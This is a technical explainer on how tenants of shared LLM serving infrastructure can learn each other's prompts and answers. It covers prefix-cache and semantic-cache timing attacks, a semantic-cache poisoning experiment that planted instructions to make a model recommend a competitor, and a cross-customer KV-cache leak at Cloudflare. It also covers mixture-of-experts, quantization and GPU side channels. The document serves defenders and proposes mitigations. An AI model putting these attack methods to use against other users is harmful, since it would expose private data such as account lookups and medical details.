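Anyone who can send raw text to the server can copy any opening they know, and that may be more people than the bank intends. According to vLLM, the engine's built-in key check covers only some of the server's web addresses. Others run the model for anyone who can connect, so an employee on the right part of the office network might not need a key. The guide recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that lets through only the addresses users need.

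### Guessing a field instead of a text

Internal prompts are easy to guess because software writes most of each one. A clerk picks an account and a month on a form, and the application sends "Show transactions for account n in month m". Another clerk who knows the wording has to guess only the account and the month.

Addagada uses this request to show how much a template helps an attacker. An eight-digit account number has only $10^8$ possibilities, compared with $10^{83}$ for 16 tokens of free text. If the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch or issuer, $10^4$ to $10^6$ possibilities remain.

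At 5,000 requests per minute, a limit OpenAI has set for some customers, trying $10^8$ account numbers would take two weeks, $10^6$ would take over three hours, and $10^4$ would take two minutes. The victim's entry also has to stay in the cache throughout the search. If the cache holds 250,000 tokens and each wrong guess adds one 16-token block, it fills up after about 15,600 guesses and starts evicting old entries. An attacker could finish the search of $10^4$ values but probably not the larger searches, unless somebody looked up the same account again.

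On SGLang, with a tokenizer that treats each digit as a token, the whole account number would take at most 80 guesses.

An attacker may not need to search at all. Addagada distinguishes four goals, which differ enormously in cost:

| Goal | Example at the bank | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | What did the investigator write? | $V^L$ for $L$ tokens of free text and a vocabulary of $V$, or the number of possible values for a field |
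| Identification | Which of these 300 accounts did my colleague look up? | 300 |
| Confirmation | Has anyone looked up account 12345678? | 1 |
| Enumeration | Which of our branch's 5,000 customers has anyone looked up? | 5,000 |

Enumeration takes one guess for every entry on a list. Identification also goes through a list one guess at a time, but can stop at the first hit. Confirmation takes the fewest guesses because the attacker already has the value and only wants to know whether it is in the cache. A customer who suspects an investigation, or a clerk that customer has bribed, needs only confirmation.

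With 16-token cache blocks, an attacker therefore cannot feasibly rebuild an investigator's notes but can check one account with a single guess. Longer blocks make rebuilding the notes harder but hardly affect checking an account, as long as the attacker knows the rest of the block. In Addagada's example, the rest probably includes the month, so an attacker who doesn't know it would need up to twelve guesses to check one account over a year.

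### How many requests a guess takes

Addagada estimates the number of requests an attack needs by counting candidates, and gets the success rates from a simulation. Whether a single request can confirm an account number depends on where the application puts the number in the prompt.

If the number comes at the end of the prompt, a right guess saves only one block, or about 0.9 milliseconds on Addagada's GPU. With delays that vary by a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, an attacker relying on a single reply would misjudge the guess about 46% of the time, which is close to chance. If about 1,400 tokens of standard instructions follow the number, one reply is almost always enough to tell whether the guess was right.

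Sun and Xiao's queueing attack can detect a difference of even one block, or 16 tokens. Their vLLM server processed at most 2,048 tokens per step. An attacker can choose the lengths of the surrounding requests so that a 16-token difference determines whether most of those requests finish in one step or the next. A full step took about 150 milliseconds on their GPU, so the attacker can look for a delay of about that length instead of 0.9 milliseconds.

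One reading took as few as four requests on an idle engine. Under load, it took from 20 requests for a 4,096-token text to 176 for a 256-token text. An employee could easily send even 176 requests. A company's internal server may also be idle every night, which would give an employee more chances for a clean reading than an outsider would have on a busy public service.

### Field guessing on a medical form

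In *InputSnatch*, an early experiment, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested field guessing by an attacker with limited time. They built a medical advice application whose form asked for age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and the patient's main concern. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in vLLM. The application padded the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters, so their positions were predictable.

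The attacker guessed the first field, filled the later ones with random text, and timed the reply. After a hit, the attacker kept that value and moved to the next field. To learn which values tend to occur together, the researchers used about 16,000 records from conversations between patients and doctors. An attacker who knows a patient's age and gender can then try the more likely diseases first.

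They tested four guessing methods on 400 cases, half from the same records and half written by ChatGPT. They measured results first with no practical limits, then with limits of five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. The table gives the best result of any method.

| Recovered exactly | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Disease history | 62% | 67.5% |
| Symptoms | 13.5% | 53.75% |
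| All six fields | 12.5% | 49% |

The 62% and the 13.5% come from different methods, so no single attack achieved both. The method that reached 62% has a published average running time of 348 seconds, longer than the five-minute limit, so the 62% may be slightly too high. Even random guesses based on the training records found the disease in 45.5% of cases, so much of the success evidently came from many patients having the same few diseases.

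Symptoms vary more, so finding them takes far more guesses. The most successful method averaged about 500,000 attempts per case without limits and about 2,200 with them. A company that sets no rate limit on its internal server would remove one obstacle for an attacker, but the size of the cache would remain another.

Zheng and colleagues say that their attack can't link an illness to a particular user, which they consider a critical limitation. That limitation doesn't protect the bank's customers, because an account number identifies its owner.

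### Caches that match by meaning

Many internal platforms also keep a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. "How do I report a stolen card?" and "My card was stolen, whom do I tell?" can receive the same stored answer, and the second question never reaches the model. An embedding model $f$ turns each question into a list of numbers. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe it, a new question $p$ matches a stored question $q$ if

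$$\operatorname{sim}(f(p), f(q)) \ge \tau,$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how close the two lists are and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold produces more hits, but also more wrong answers.

An attacker can hit a semantic cache without knowing the victim's exact words. Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. They grouped 200,000 legal consultations by meaning, then searched the groups for questions that would match a victim's. Because a hit skips the model, their timing test distinguished hits from misses every time.

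Across thirteen areas of law, the share of victims' questions that the attack found ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents. The percentages for individual areas are rough because each had only about 30 test questions. A match also revealed less than it did on the medical form, since it showed what the victim asked about but not how they worded it.

A cache hit gives the attacker the answer that the model wrote for the victim. If that answer contains private details, the attacker can read them directly instead of having to infer them. This can also happen without an attack. Two requests for an account's transactions are almost identical in wording and meaning when the account numbers differ by one digit, so a loose similarity threshold could send one customer's transactions to another.

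A salt works in a prefix cache because a lookup there requires equal fingerprints, but a semantic cache looks for the nearest stored question. Adding a salt to the question's text might move its list of numbers slightly, but not necessarily far enough to keep two customers' questions from matching. A salt kept outside the text wouldn't affect the comparison. Addagada therefore concludes that the operator has to partition the index, the collection of stored questions that the cache searches. Each trust domain needs its own part, and its searches must stay within that part.

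Microsoft sells a gateway with a semantic cache that can do this. Microsoft's *azure openai semantic cache lookup policy* lets operators divide the cache with an optional `vary-by` rule. Its example divides the cache by subscription, which in this product represents a set of access keys. If each of the bank's three applications had one subscription, this rule would separate the applications but leave all the chatbot's customers in the same partition. Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy*, which covers a broader range of models, advises operators to use user or user-group identifiers to control access between users.

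Microsoft also recommends that a semantic cache ignore system messages when comparing questions. In a prefix cache, the fraud team's instructions help to keep its prompts separate from those of the branches. A semantic cache with this setting removes those instructions before it looks for a match, so a clerk wouldn't need to know them to match one of the fraud team's questions.

People who share a semantic cache can plant answers in it as well as detect them. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the NDSS conference in February 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues filled GPTCache with questions about cancelling a subscription, each with an added instruction that made the model recommend a competitor. They then sent 100 ordinary customer questions on the same subject. At the default threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% matched a planted entry, with a peak of 72%. Writing 500 such planted questions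 cost $0.75. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the test cache held no legitimate entries that could match instead. Asking a second model to check each match reduced the average to 27%, and GPTCache has added such a check as an option. At the bank, a chatbot customer might use the same method to give other customers a false telephone number for reporting stolen cards.

### When colleagues can be trusted

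Companies often reply that colleagues can share a cache safely because they trust each other, which is true if everyone may already see everything that goes into the prompts. The engineering firm whose staff can open all its files would gain nothing from separate caches and would lose some speed. A fraud investigator at the bank can look up any account openly, so they have no reason to time replies.

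An employer also has more power over an insider than a provider has over an anonymous customer. It knows who holds each key, can keep records of requests and can dismiss anyone who misuses their access. That will deter some people. But a confirmation attack can be a single request that looks like ordinary work, and the employer is unlikely to notice it unless it already has reason to suspect the sender.

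The argument fails when a company restricts what its staff may see. The bank's database may block a clerk from seeing the transactions of a customer at another branch. But the model has to process the clerk's request before it can query the database, so the clerk can time the first part of the reply even if the database later denies access. The access rule protects the transactions but doesn't hide the fact that somebody recently asked about them. An intruder who steals the clerk's password can learn the same thing.

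Ethical walls are a stricter case. These rules stop information passing between parts of a firm whose clients or duties conflict, such as a bank's merger advisers and its traders. The firm must keep their information separate even if it trusts all of them.

Trust between colleagues doesn't extend to the chatbot's customers, who are members of the public. The bank could give the chatbot its own server, which would keep customers' probes away from prompts written by staff. Customers would still share that server's cache with each other, and the bank can't run a separate server for each of the 50,000. It has to separate them on shared machines, for instance by giving each customer their own salt in the prefix cache and their own partition in the semantic cache.

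## Cloudflare's 2026 leak of text between customers

Giving each customer a cache salt stops customers from testing one another's prompts, but it doesn't prevent leaks when the engine reads the wrong memory. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 replies from Cloudflare's Workers AI service contained text from other customers' requests. All 155 came from GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and were replies to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, roughly half a million English words. The recipients didn't have to guess a prompt or time a reply to get the text.

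The leak exposed customers' text directly, but it came from the same sharing that creates side channels. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

### How old text got into new replies

Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of servers, which, as Chen and colleagues explain, lets it tune and scale each group independently. Prefill produces the KV cache and decode needs it, so the cache has to move between machines. NVIDIA's *Disaggregation* describes how SGLang does this:

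1. The decode server reserves memory pages, or blocks, for the prompt and tells the prefill server where they are.
2. The prefill server processes the prompt and writes the keys and values over the network, directly into those pages.
3. Once the transfer is complete, the decode server reads the pages and generates the answer.

The engine doesn't erase a page between requests. The next request to get the page writes over the old contents. Engines commonly do this for speed, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, and it is safe as long as each request fills every page before reading it.

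Cloudflare advertised that GLM-5.3 could handle 1,048,576 tokens of text at once (its context window), but the cache on Cloudflare's prefill servers had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to reject prompts too long for the cache with an error.

SGLang marked these prompts as rejected and internally replaced each one with a one-token placeholder, which should have gone no further. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) explains that a later check tested whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued. The prefill server wrote one page for the placeholder, but the decode server read all the pages it had reserved for the full prompt.

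Suppose a page holds 64 tokens and a customer sends a 700,000-token prompt. The decode server reserves 10,938 pages, but only one receives new data. The other 10,937 still hold whatever earlier requests left there. The model computes its weighted averages over the keys and values in all the pages, which carry no record of whose text they came from. In the incident, the model therefore continued from other customers' text as if it were the prompt, and the customer received a fluent answer with HTTP status code 200, which means success.

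The prefill servers may have had less room than the model needed because Cloudflare saved memory mainly on the decode servers. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, published three weeks before the launch, describes how the company served the previous version, GLM-5.2. On the decode servers, it compressed the weights to four bits per number, which left room for about 1.18 million tokens of cache. On the prefill servers, it kept eight-bit weights because they made prefill faster, and it generally stored the cache there at 16 bits per number instead of eight. Both choices leave room for fewer tokens. If Cloudflare set up GLM-5.3 the same way, a full-length prompt would fit on the decode servers but not on the prefill servers.

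Other operators had trouble fitting such long prompts too. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* gives SGLang settings that limit the context to 500,000 tokens on one type of GPU and 250,000 on another. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) reports that the full million-token context was impossible on the hardware it covers until the engine could move part of the cache out of GPU memory. An operator using either of NVIDIA's limits would have rejected the prompts that caused trouble at Cloudflare.

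### From bug report to disclosure

The SGLang bug was public before Cloudflare launched the model. Cornelißen and Digital Matters give these dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | An SGLang user reports that aborted prefill requests make the decode server generate garbage |
| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 with the undersized prefill cache |
| 8 September | Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme |
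| 9 September | Cloudflare reproduces the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident, withdraws the model at 14:00 UTC and restores it at 19:40 |
| 19 October | SGLang releases version 0.5.22, the oldest version that Cloudflare recommends |
| 26 October | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

The July report described nonsense in the output rather than a data leak, which may be why nobody treated it as urgent, but the same fault could cause either. A decode server would probably generate gibberish if its leftover pages came from many unrelated requests, but it could produce readable text if it read a long stretch of a single earlier prompt. Developers who see garbage from a shared server therefore have reason to investigate its source.

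Cloudflare's tests before launch also missed the fault. They checked status codes and the speed and streaming of replies, but not whether the answers were correct. A speed test with a long enough prompt might have helped reveal it. Cloudflare measured a prefill speed of about 10,160 tokens per second for GLM-5.2, so processing 700,000 tokens takes more than a minute. A one-token placeholder takes almost no time, so unless most of the prompt was already cached, the first word of a faulty answer would have arrived much sooner than expected.

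Cloudflare closed the leak less than a day after receiving the report. On 9 September, its status page mentioned only "increased errors". Cloudflare published the full explanation nearly seven weeks later, on the same day the SGLang team published its own. Waiting for a fixed version of SGLang protected other operators who had the same bug, but Cloudflare could have used the status page to disclose that customers' data had been exposed, and it didn't need to describe the bug to do so.

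Cornelißen and Digital Matters both point out that Cloudflare's account doesn't say whether it notified the affected customers. Those who received somebody else's text would need to know, and so would those whose text it was. Cloudflare can easily find the recipients because it identified the 155 replies. To find the customers whose text leaked, it would need the replies themselves or a record of which requests had last used the pages.

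Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately, and said the affected requests looked like normal use of long contexts. The low number of affected replies, 155 in about two weeks, fits that explanation. But an attacker's request would have looked much the same, because triggering the bug took only a very long prompt. At Cloudflare's price of $1.40 per million input tokens, a prompt just over the limit costs about 95 cents. Even without deliberate exploitation, the text reached people who shouldn't have had it.

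Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window, and began comparing the two sizes before each deployment. It also patched SGLang to reject over-long prompts before any data moves between machines. The larger cache alone would have prevented this incident, but the patch also protects against future configuration mistakes.

With SGLang 1.0, released on 4 December, LMSYS began treating it as a bug if the engine silently ignores or replaces a setting that an operator has chosen explicitly. LMSYS's example concerns a different setting, so operators should still check that the cache can hold the longest prompt they allow.

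### Writes that arrive too late

While fixing the bug, the SGLang team found a wider class of faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". In ordinary programming, a use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using memory after giving it up, though the memory may now hold something else. In a split deployment, the program that gives up the memory and the one that keeps writing to it run on different machines.

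Suppose a customer cancels a long request while the prefill server is still sending its cache. The decode server frees the reserved pages and gives them to a second customer. If the prefill server doesn't stop in time, its remaining writes land in pages that now belong to the second customer, whose answer may then draw on the first customer's prompt.

In the Cloudflare incident, the decode server read old contents because the expected data never arrived, whereas a late write happens when data arrives after it should have stopped. A late write requires only that a request end at the wrong moment, not an unusually long prompt or a mismatched configuration, and users often cancel requests. Cornelißen reports that default configurations have been affected since the 0.4 series of early 2025. It isn't clear whether late writes ever exposed a real customer's text.

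The fixes depend on which program transfers the cache between machines:

| SGLang version | Protection against these faults |
|---|---|
| 0.5.19 and 0.5.20 | Temporary workaround through environment variables |
| 0.5.21 | On by default for transfers with Mooncake or NIXL |
| 0.5.22 | Extended to transfers with MORI |
| 0.5.23 | Some further individual fixes |

Older release series don't receive the fixes. According to the SGLang team, a single server that runs both stages without transferring a cache this way isn't affected.

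The timing of the memory reservation also matters. SGLang's *PD Disaggregation* says that the decode server reserves pages before prefill finishes by default. A newer option delays the reservation until prefill is done, which shortens the time during which a cancelled request can leave writes in transit. SGLang describes the option as a way to free up memory, not as a security measure.

Cloudflare had already built a check for mistakes of this general kind. It wrote in August that, with hundreds of requests sharing one physical cache, "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". The check gives each page a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. Before decode reads a page, the server compares the page's tag with the one expected for that request, and stops the request if they differ. In Cloudflare's tests, the check reduced throughput by less than 1%.

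The tags probably wouldn't have caught this leak, even if Cloudflare had turned them on for GLM-5.3. The decode server had properly reserved every page it read, so the tags would have matched. A tag shows which request a page belongs to, but not whether the right data has arrived in it, and a late write doesn't change the tag.

SGLang now has an optional checksum that tests the contents instead. A checksum is a short number calculated from data, and it almost always changes when the data does. The decode server compares the checksum of the cache it received with that of the cache the prefill server sent. This can detect pages that a late write altered before the comparison. It would catch a repeat of the Cloudflare incident only if it covered all the reserved pages, because a checksum of the one page that prefill sent would match. The option is off by default because it adds work, and it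 doesn't yet support every model architecture.

### Exposure without a guess

The incident differs from the prefix-cache attacks in what an attacker needs and what they get:

| | Prefix-cache side channel | Cloudflare's leak |
|---|---|---|
| What the other customer learns | Whether a guess was right | Part of the text itself |
| What they have to know | Most or all of the text being tested | Nothing |
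| Whose text they learn about | Anyone who sent the guessed text | Whoever used the memory earlier |
| Whether the engine is working as designed | Yes | No |
| Whether a cache salt prevents it | Yes, if customers have different salts | No |

A salt affects only how the engine looks up cached text. The decode server read the strangers' pages without a lookup, because it had reserved them, so different salts would have made no difference. Turning off prefix caching wouldn't have prevented the leak either, since an engine without a prefix cache still reuses memory.

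Erasing pages before reuse would have prevented the leak. The model would have read blank pages and probably produced nonsense, but not another customer's text. Erasing wouldn't stop late writes, which arrive after the page has a new owner. Services other than model servers can expose leftover data too. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers service, which runs customers' programs, could expose disk data from earlier workloads.

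Direct exposure is worse for the victim because it reveals text that nobody could have guessed. It is less useful to someone with a particular target, who would have to keep sending long prompts and hope that the leftover text was what they wanted. It is also easier to repair, because Cloudflare could remove this leak completely by fixing a bug, whereas the timing difference comes from the reuse that makes a prefix cache useful.

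Some direct exposures also need a break-in. In November, an intruder exploited a different SGLang flaw to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. At Cloudflare, ordinary customers received other people's text without breaking in.

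### The same bug with one tenant

If the engineering firm with its own copy of a model had run the same software with the same settings, an overlong prompt would have produced text from the firm's own earlier requests, which all its engineers are allowed to see anyway.

The answer would still have been wrong. An engineer who submitted the documents for one bridge might have received a fluent reply based on the load calculations for another. At an engineering firm, such an error could do more harm than a leak.

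The bank whose merger advisers and traders share a server would have had an internal leak as well as wrong answers. A trader who submitted many years of company filings could have received part of an adviser's letter, including the name of a takeover target. With separate servers, each group could have received only its own text.

A small dedicated deployment might have avoided the bug, because the firm could run prefill and decode together on its eight GPUs. A large company that splits the two stages would have the same fault as Cloudflare, no matter how many tenants it serves.

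It might also take longer to notice, because text from a colleague's project may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, whereas a customer who receives a stranger's text can tell that something has gone badly wrong. Cornelißen advises operators to compare the cache size in SGLang's startup log with the context length they have set, and to check again whenever they change the model's weights, how the weights are compressed or how the model is divided among GPUs.

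## Tenants that share a batch or a GPU but not a cache

Suppose the bank's merger advisers and traders share a model server but have separate cache salts, and the engine has no bug like the one that exposed leftover cache pages at Cloudflare. A trader can no longer hit an adviser's cache entry. But both groups' requests still wait in one queue, run in the same batches and use the same GPU, so a trader may be able to observe some effects of the advisers' work.

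### What a neighbour's load reveals

An adviser's long document slows down everyone else on the server in two ways. During prefill, processing the document makes each step longer. Once the answer begins, every decode pass has to read the adviser's KV cache along with those of the other requests in the batch. A salt doesn't reduce the amount of memory read, because it only limits which stored blocks a request may reuse.

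Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, approximate the time for one decode pass as

$$T \approx \frac{a\,F}{W} + b,$$

where $F$ is the number of tokens in all the running requests, $a$ is the size of one token's cache in bytes, $W$ is the speed at which the GPU reads memory, and $b$ is the rest of the work. Qwen3-8B, the model in their tests, stores about 147 KB per token, and their L40S GPU can read up to 864 GB per second. A 10,000-token document therefore adds about 1.7 milliseconds to every gap between tokens in the other users' answers, for as long as its own answer takes. A trader who requests a long answer can average hundreds of such gaps.

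Their vLLM server ran 16 requests at a time. When half to three quarters of these came from an attacker who forced very long answers, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%, but the gaps between their tokens grew by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. The researchers then trained a small classifier to estimate, from the gaps in one user's own answers, how full the server's KV cache was. Its estimates followed the true figure as the cache filled and emptied. The researchers wanted to use these estimates to time an attack that overloads the server, but a spy could use them too.

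The signal is coarse because it gives only a total. Ten advisers with short questions look much like one adviser with a long document, and the total contains none of their text. On a public server with hundreds of customers, it would reveal little about any one of them. But on a bank's internal server, a trader who knows that only the advisers work at two in the morning could notice them preparing a deal.

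Sun and Xiao argue that separate salts completely hide whether two tenants sent the same text, but only if the victim's answers have fixed lengths and the victim's later requests don't depend on what those answers contain. In ordinary use, answers vary in length, and a one-line refusal frees its place in the batch sooner than a page of analysis does. If the adviser is the only other user, a trader might be able to tell whether the model refused the adviser's request or answered it with an analysis.

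This would probably be much harder at large providers, where Sun and Xiao found no sign that one request's load affects another's reply time. But they measured only the time to first token, so there could still be a signal in the gaps between later tokens, where Wang and colleagues found theirs.

Sun and Xiao's argument also requires that a step's duration depend on how many tokens it contains and not on what they are. They point out that mixture-of-experts models don't meet this condition.

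### Experts with limited room

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In some designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. When customers share a batch, one customer's tokens can therefore affect whether an expert processes another's.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, turned this dependence into an attack on a design called expert-choice routing. The router scores every token in the batch for every expert, and each expert takes the $K$ tokens with the highest scores:

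$$K = \frac{B\,L\,\gamma}{N}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of requests in the batch, $L$ is the length of each request in tokens, $N$ is the number of experts and $\gamma$ is the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert takes 160 tokens. Tokens that no expert takes skip the layer.

The attacker fills an expert's places with text that it scores highly, leaving one place free. The attacker then sends the known beginning of the victim's message, followed by a guess at the next token. The guess and the victim's real token compete for the last place, and the attacker works out from the model's output whether the expert took the guess:

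| The router scores the guess | Guess first in the batch | Victim first in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Above the victim's token | Taken | Taken |
| Below the victim's token | Dropped | Dropped |
| The same, because it is the same token | Taken | Dropped |

The attacker sends each guess twice, reversing the order the second time. The result changes with the order only if the guess is correct. Once a guess proves correct, the attacker moves on to the next token. An attacker who already has a complete candidate message can confirm it with two queries.

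The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, with about 100 queries per letter. But the researchers used only the first two layers of the Mixtral model and replaced its normal router with expert choice. They limited the guesses to 27 characters and rounded some of the model's numbers to produce exact ties. They also assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model, controls the order of the batch, and can repeatedly get the victim's message into the same batch as the attacker's own. The attacker has to consider every route a token could take through the experts. Two layers of eight experts allow $2^{16}$, or 65,536, routes, while Mixtral's full 32 layers would allow $2^{256}$. The researchers called the attack infeasible against real systems.

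The leak also depends on a design that an operator can avoid. Mixtral's router sends each token to the two experts that score highest for it, and those experts process every token they receive. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that in training, a cap on tokens per expert makes one example depend on the others in its batch, and removing the cap removes the dependence. The same holds when a model serves customers. Anyone can check the routing code of an open model, but customers of a closed one have to trust the provider.

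Routing without a cap still leaves a trace in the hardware, because the text determines which experts run. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker can infer a prompt from how many tokens each expert receives, and the answer from which experts the model uses for each new token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) concludes that a full record of these choices is nearly as sensitive as the text. How to obtain such a record through a side channel is outside that paper's scope. This is the hard part for another tenant, because a customer who only sends prompts sees one total time for a batch, not which experts ran.

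### A scale shared by the whole batch

A more recent leak comes from quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. For the numbers that a model calculates while it runs, an engine can choose the scale on the spot. With eight-bit integers, the scale is

$$\alpha = \frac{\max - \min}{255},$$

and the engine rounds every number to a multiple of $\alpha$. If it takes the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, one customer's numbers affect how it rounds another's. Suppose a trader's numbers range from −2 to 2. A value of 0.300 then rounds to 0.298. If an adviser's text produces a 10 in the same batch, the steps become three times as large and the trader's value rounds to 0.282.

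*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use such differences to work out another customer's tokens. During decode, each request in the batch contributes one new token per pass. The attacker records the probability the model gives the top token in the attacker's own answer. On a private copy of the model, the attacker then batches that answer with one candidate for the victim's token after another until the same probability appears. With an open model, the attacker needs to share a batch with the victim only once and can do all the guessing offline, where no rate limit applies. The attack targets the victim's answer as the model writes it, rather than the prompt.

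The tests used very small models running on CPUs instead of GPUs, with batches of two. On text from Wikipedia, the attack recovered 99.6% of the tokens from a 70-million-parameter model, with an average of 1,343 guesses per token, and all of the tokens from a 135-million-parameter model, with an average of 985. These rates cover only the runs that finished within four hours, which were 96 out of 100 for the smaller model and 88 out of 100 for the larger one.

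Larger batches don't necessarily stop the attack if the attacker can fill every other place in the batch with copies of one request. Noise is a bigger problem, because the attacker has to match a log probability to within about a millionth. When the researchers sent one prompt 20 times through OpenRouter with randomness turned off, the probabilities varied from run to run. Nobody has shown the attack working on a production service.

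Operators can remove this leak without giving up batching by calculating a separate scale for each token. Most engines already do this for eight-bit integers. Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's option for converting a model to eight-bit floating point at launch used one scale for the whole batch by default, while SGLang used a shared scale only if the operator chose it.

### Answers that depend on the cache

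A tenant's answer can also depend on whether its prompt was in the cache. Reusing stored keys and values would give the same result as recomputing them if arithmetic were exact, but computers round after each addition. The engine may add the same numbers in a different order when it uses the cache, so the totals can differ slightly. Occasionally that changes which token scores highest, and every later token can then change.

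*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often this happens by running Qwen2.5-7B on 80 tasks that each required a series of tool calls, with requests sent one at a time and randomness turned off. With prefix caching disabled, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. Turning caching on changed the course of 36.2% of the tasks at 16-bit precision and 75.0% at 4-bit. Across ten further runs with the tasks in varying order, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar effect with other models on school mathematics, where caching changed the text of 34 to 47% of the answers but had little effect on how many were correct.

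Equal timing may therefore not hide every trace of a cache hit, though this is only an inference. Suppose a provider lets all its customers share one cache and delays every hit until a miss would have been ready. An attacker who knows what the model answers without the cache could send a guessed prompt and look for a different answer. Sun and Xiao built a defence of this kind and list such differences as outside its scope. Other customers' requests in the batch can also change the rounding, so on a busy server the attacker would often mistake ordinary variation for a hit. The bank's separate salts avoid this leak because a trader's prompt never reuses an adviser's entry.

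### Separate engines on one GPU

Tenants that each run their own engine don't share batches, but a cloud company may still put several of them on one GPU. With time-slicing, the GPU runs each tenant's programs in turn, and each program has the whole chip until its turn ends. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides the chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors and share of the memory.

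Attacking another tenant through the hardware usually requires running a program on the same machine. Customers who rent part of a GPU can do that, but customers of a model API can send only text.

MIG partitions still share some parts. A GPU translates the addresses that programs use into physical memory addresses and keeps recent translations in a small cache. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites earlier work showing that partitions share the last level of this cache. It also finds that all partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module, share the same 256 hardware counters and the same driver, the software that manages the GPU. When a program on the GPU has read a region of the processor's memory 256 times, a counter alerts the driver, which moves the data closer to the GPU.

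Their spy repeatedly triggers such a move and counts how many more reads it completes before the data arrives, normally 20 to 30. The count rises when the driver is busy with another tenant. A classifier given about 48 seconds of these counts identified which of 20 language models the neighbour was running. Its accuracy was up to 94%, against 5% for guessing, but fell to 72% when the researchers trained it on one cloud provider's machines and tested it on another's. When the neighbour ran a small Gemma model on one prompt at a time, the spy could also estimate the combined length of prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

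A production server would probably reveal less. The length estimate relies on seeing the victim's program start up and shut down, but a serving engine keeps running between requests. The test across providers used the burst of activity while a model loads, which happens once when the server starts. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

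When tenants share NVLink, the link can also be a side channel. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated attacks that exploit contention between GPUs for the link. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that such attacks work by filling the link, which is becoming harder as links get faster.

### Separate GPUs in one machine

Tenants that each have a whole GPU may still share the machine's ordinary memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a spy program on one GPU and a language model on another. The spy program repeatedly read its own data in that memory and timed each read. Reads took longer when the other GPU was writing to memory through the same controller. On one server, a read took 845 nanoseconds when the other GPU was idle and 336 nanoseconds more when it was writing. When the other GPU used a different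 controller, it added only 0.3 nanoseconds.

The length of each slow period shows how long the model spent on an answer, and so roughly how long the answer was. If a model's refusals are short and its other answers are long, the spy may also learn whether it refused. The results varied widely with the victim. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the spy ranked the answers perfectly by length, and 50% accuracy on refusals is no better than guessing.

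| Victim | What the spy recovered |
|---|---|
| Five models with answer lengths set by the researchers | Length, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.998 |
| SGLang with answers of natural length, up to 256 tokens | Length, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | Refusals, with 95.5% accuracy |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters | Refusals, with 65% and 82% accuracy in two runs and no result in a third |
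| Mistral-7B, which rarely refused | Nothing about refusals |
| vLLM with LMCache | Nothing, not even when the model was active |

The high correlations come only from runs in which the spy could tell where each request began and ended. On the larger models, it could do so in six runs out of nine. It needed a gap of about two seconds between requests and failed when two overlapped, which happens constantly on a busy server. The victims that leaked also kept part of their model in ordinary memory because GPU space was limited, so they wrote to that memory steadily, whereas the vLLM server wrote in short bursts.

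The attack therefore mainly threatens small, lightly used servers that need more memory than their GPU has. An engineering firm that rents one GPU in a machine and runs its own model there could fit that description, even though only its own staff send requests to the model. The firm can ask its provider for a memory controller that no other customer uses, or rent the whole machine.

### LeftoverLocals

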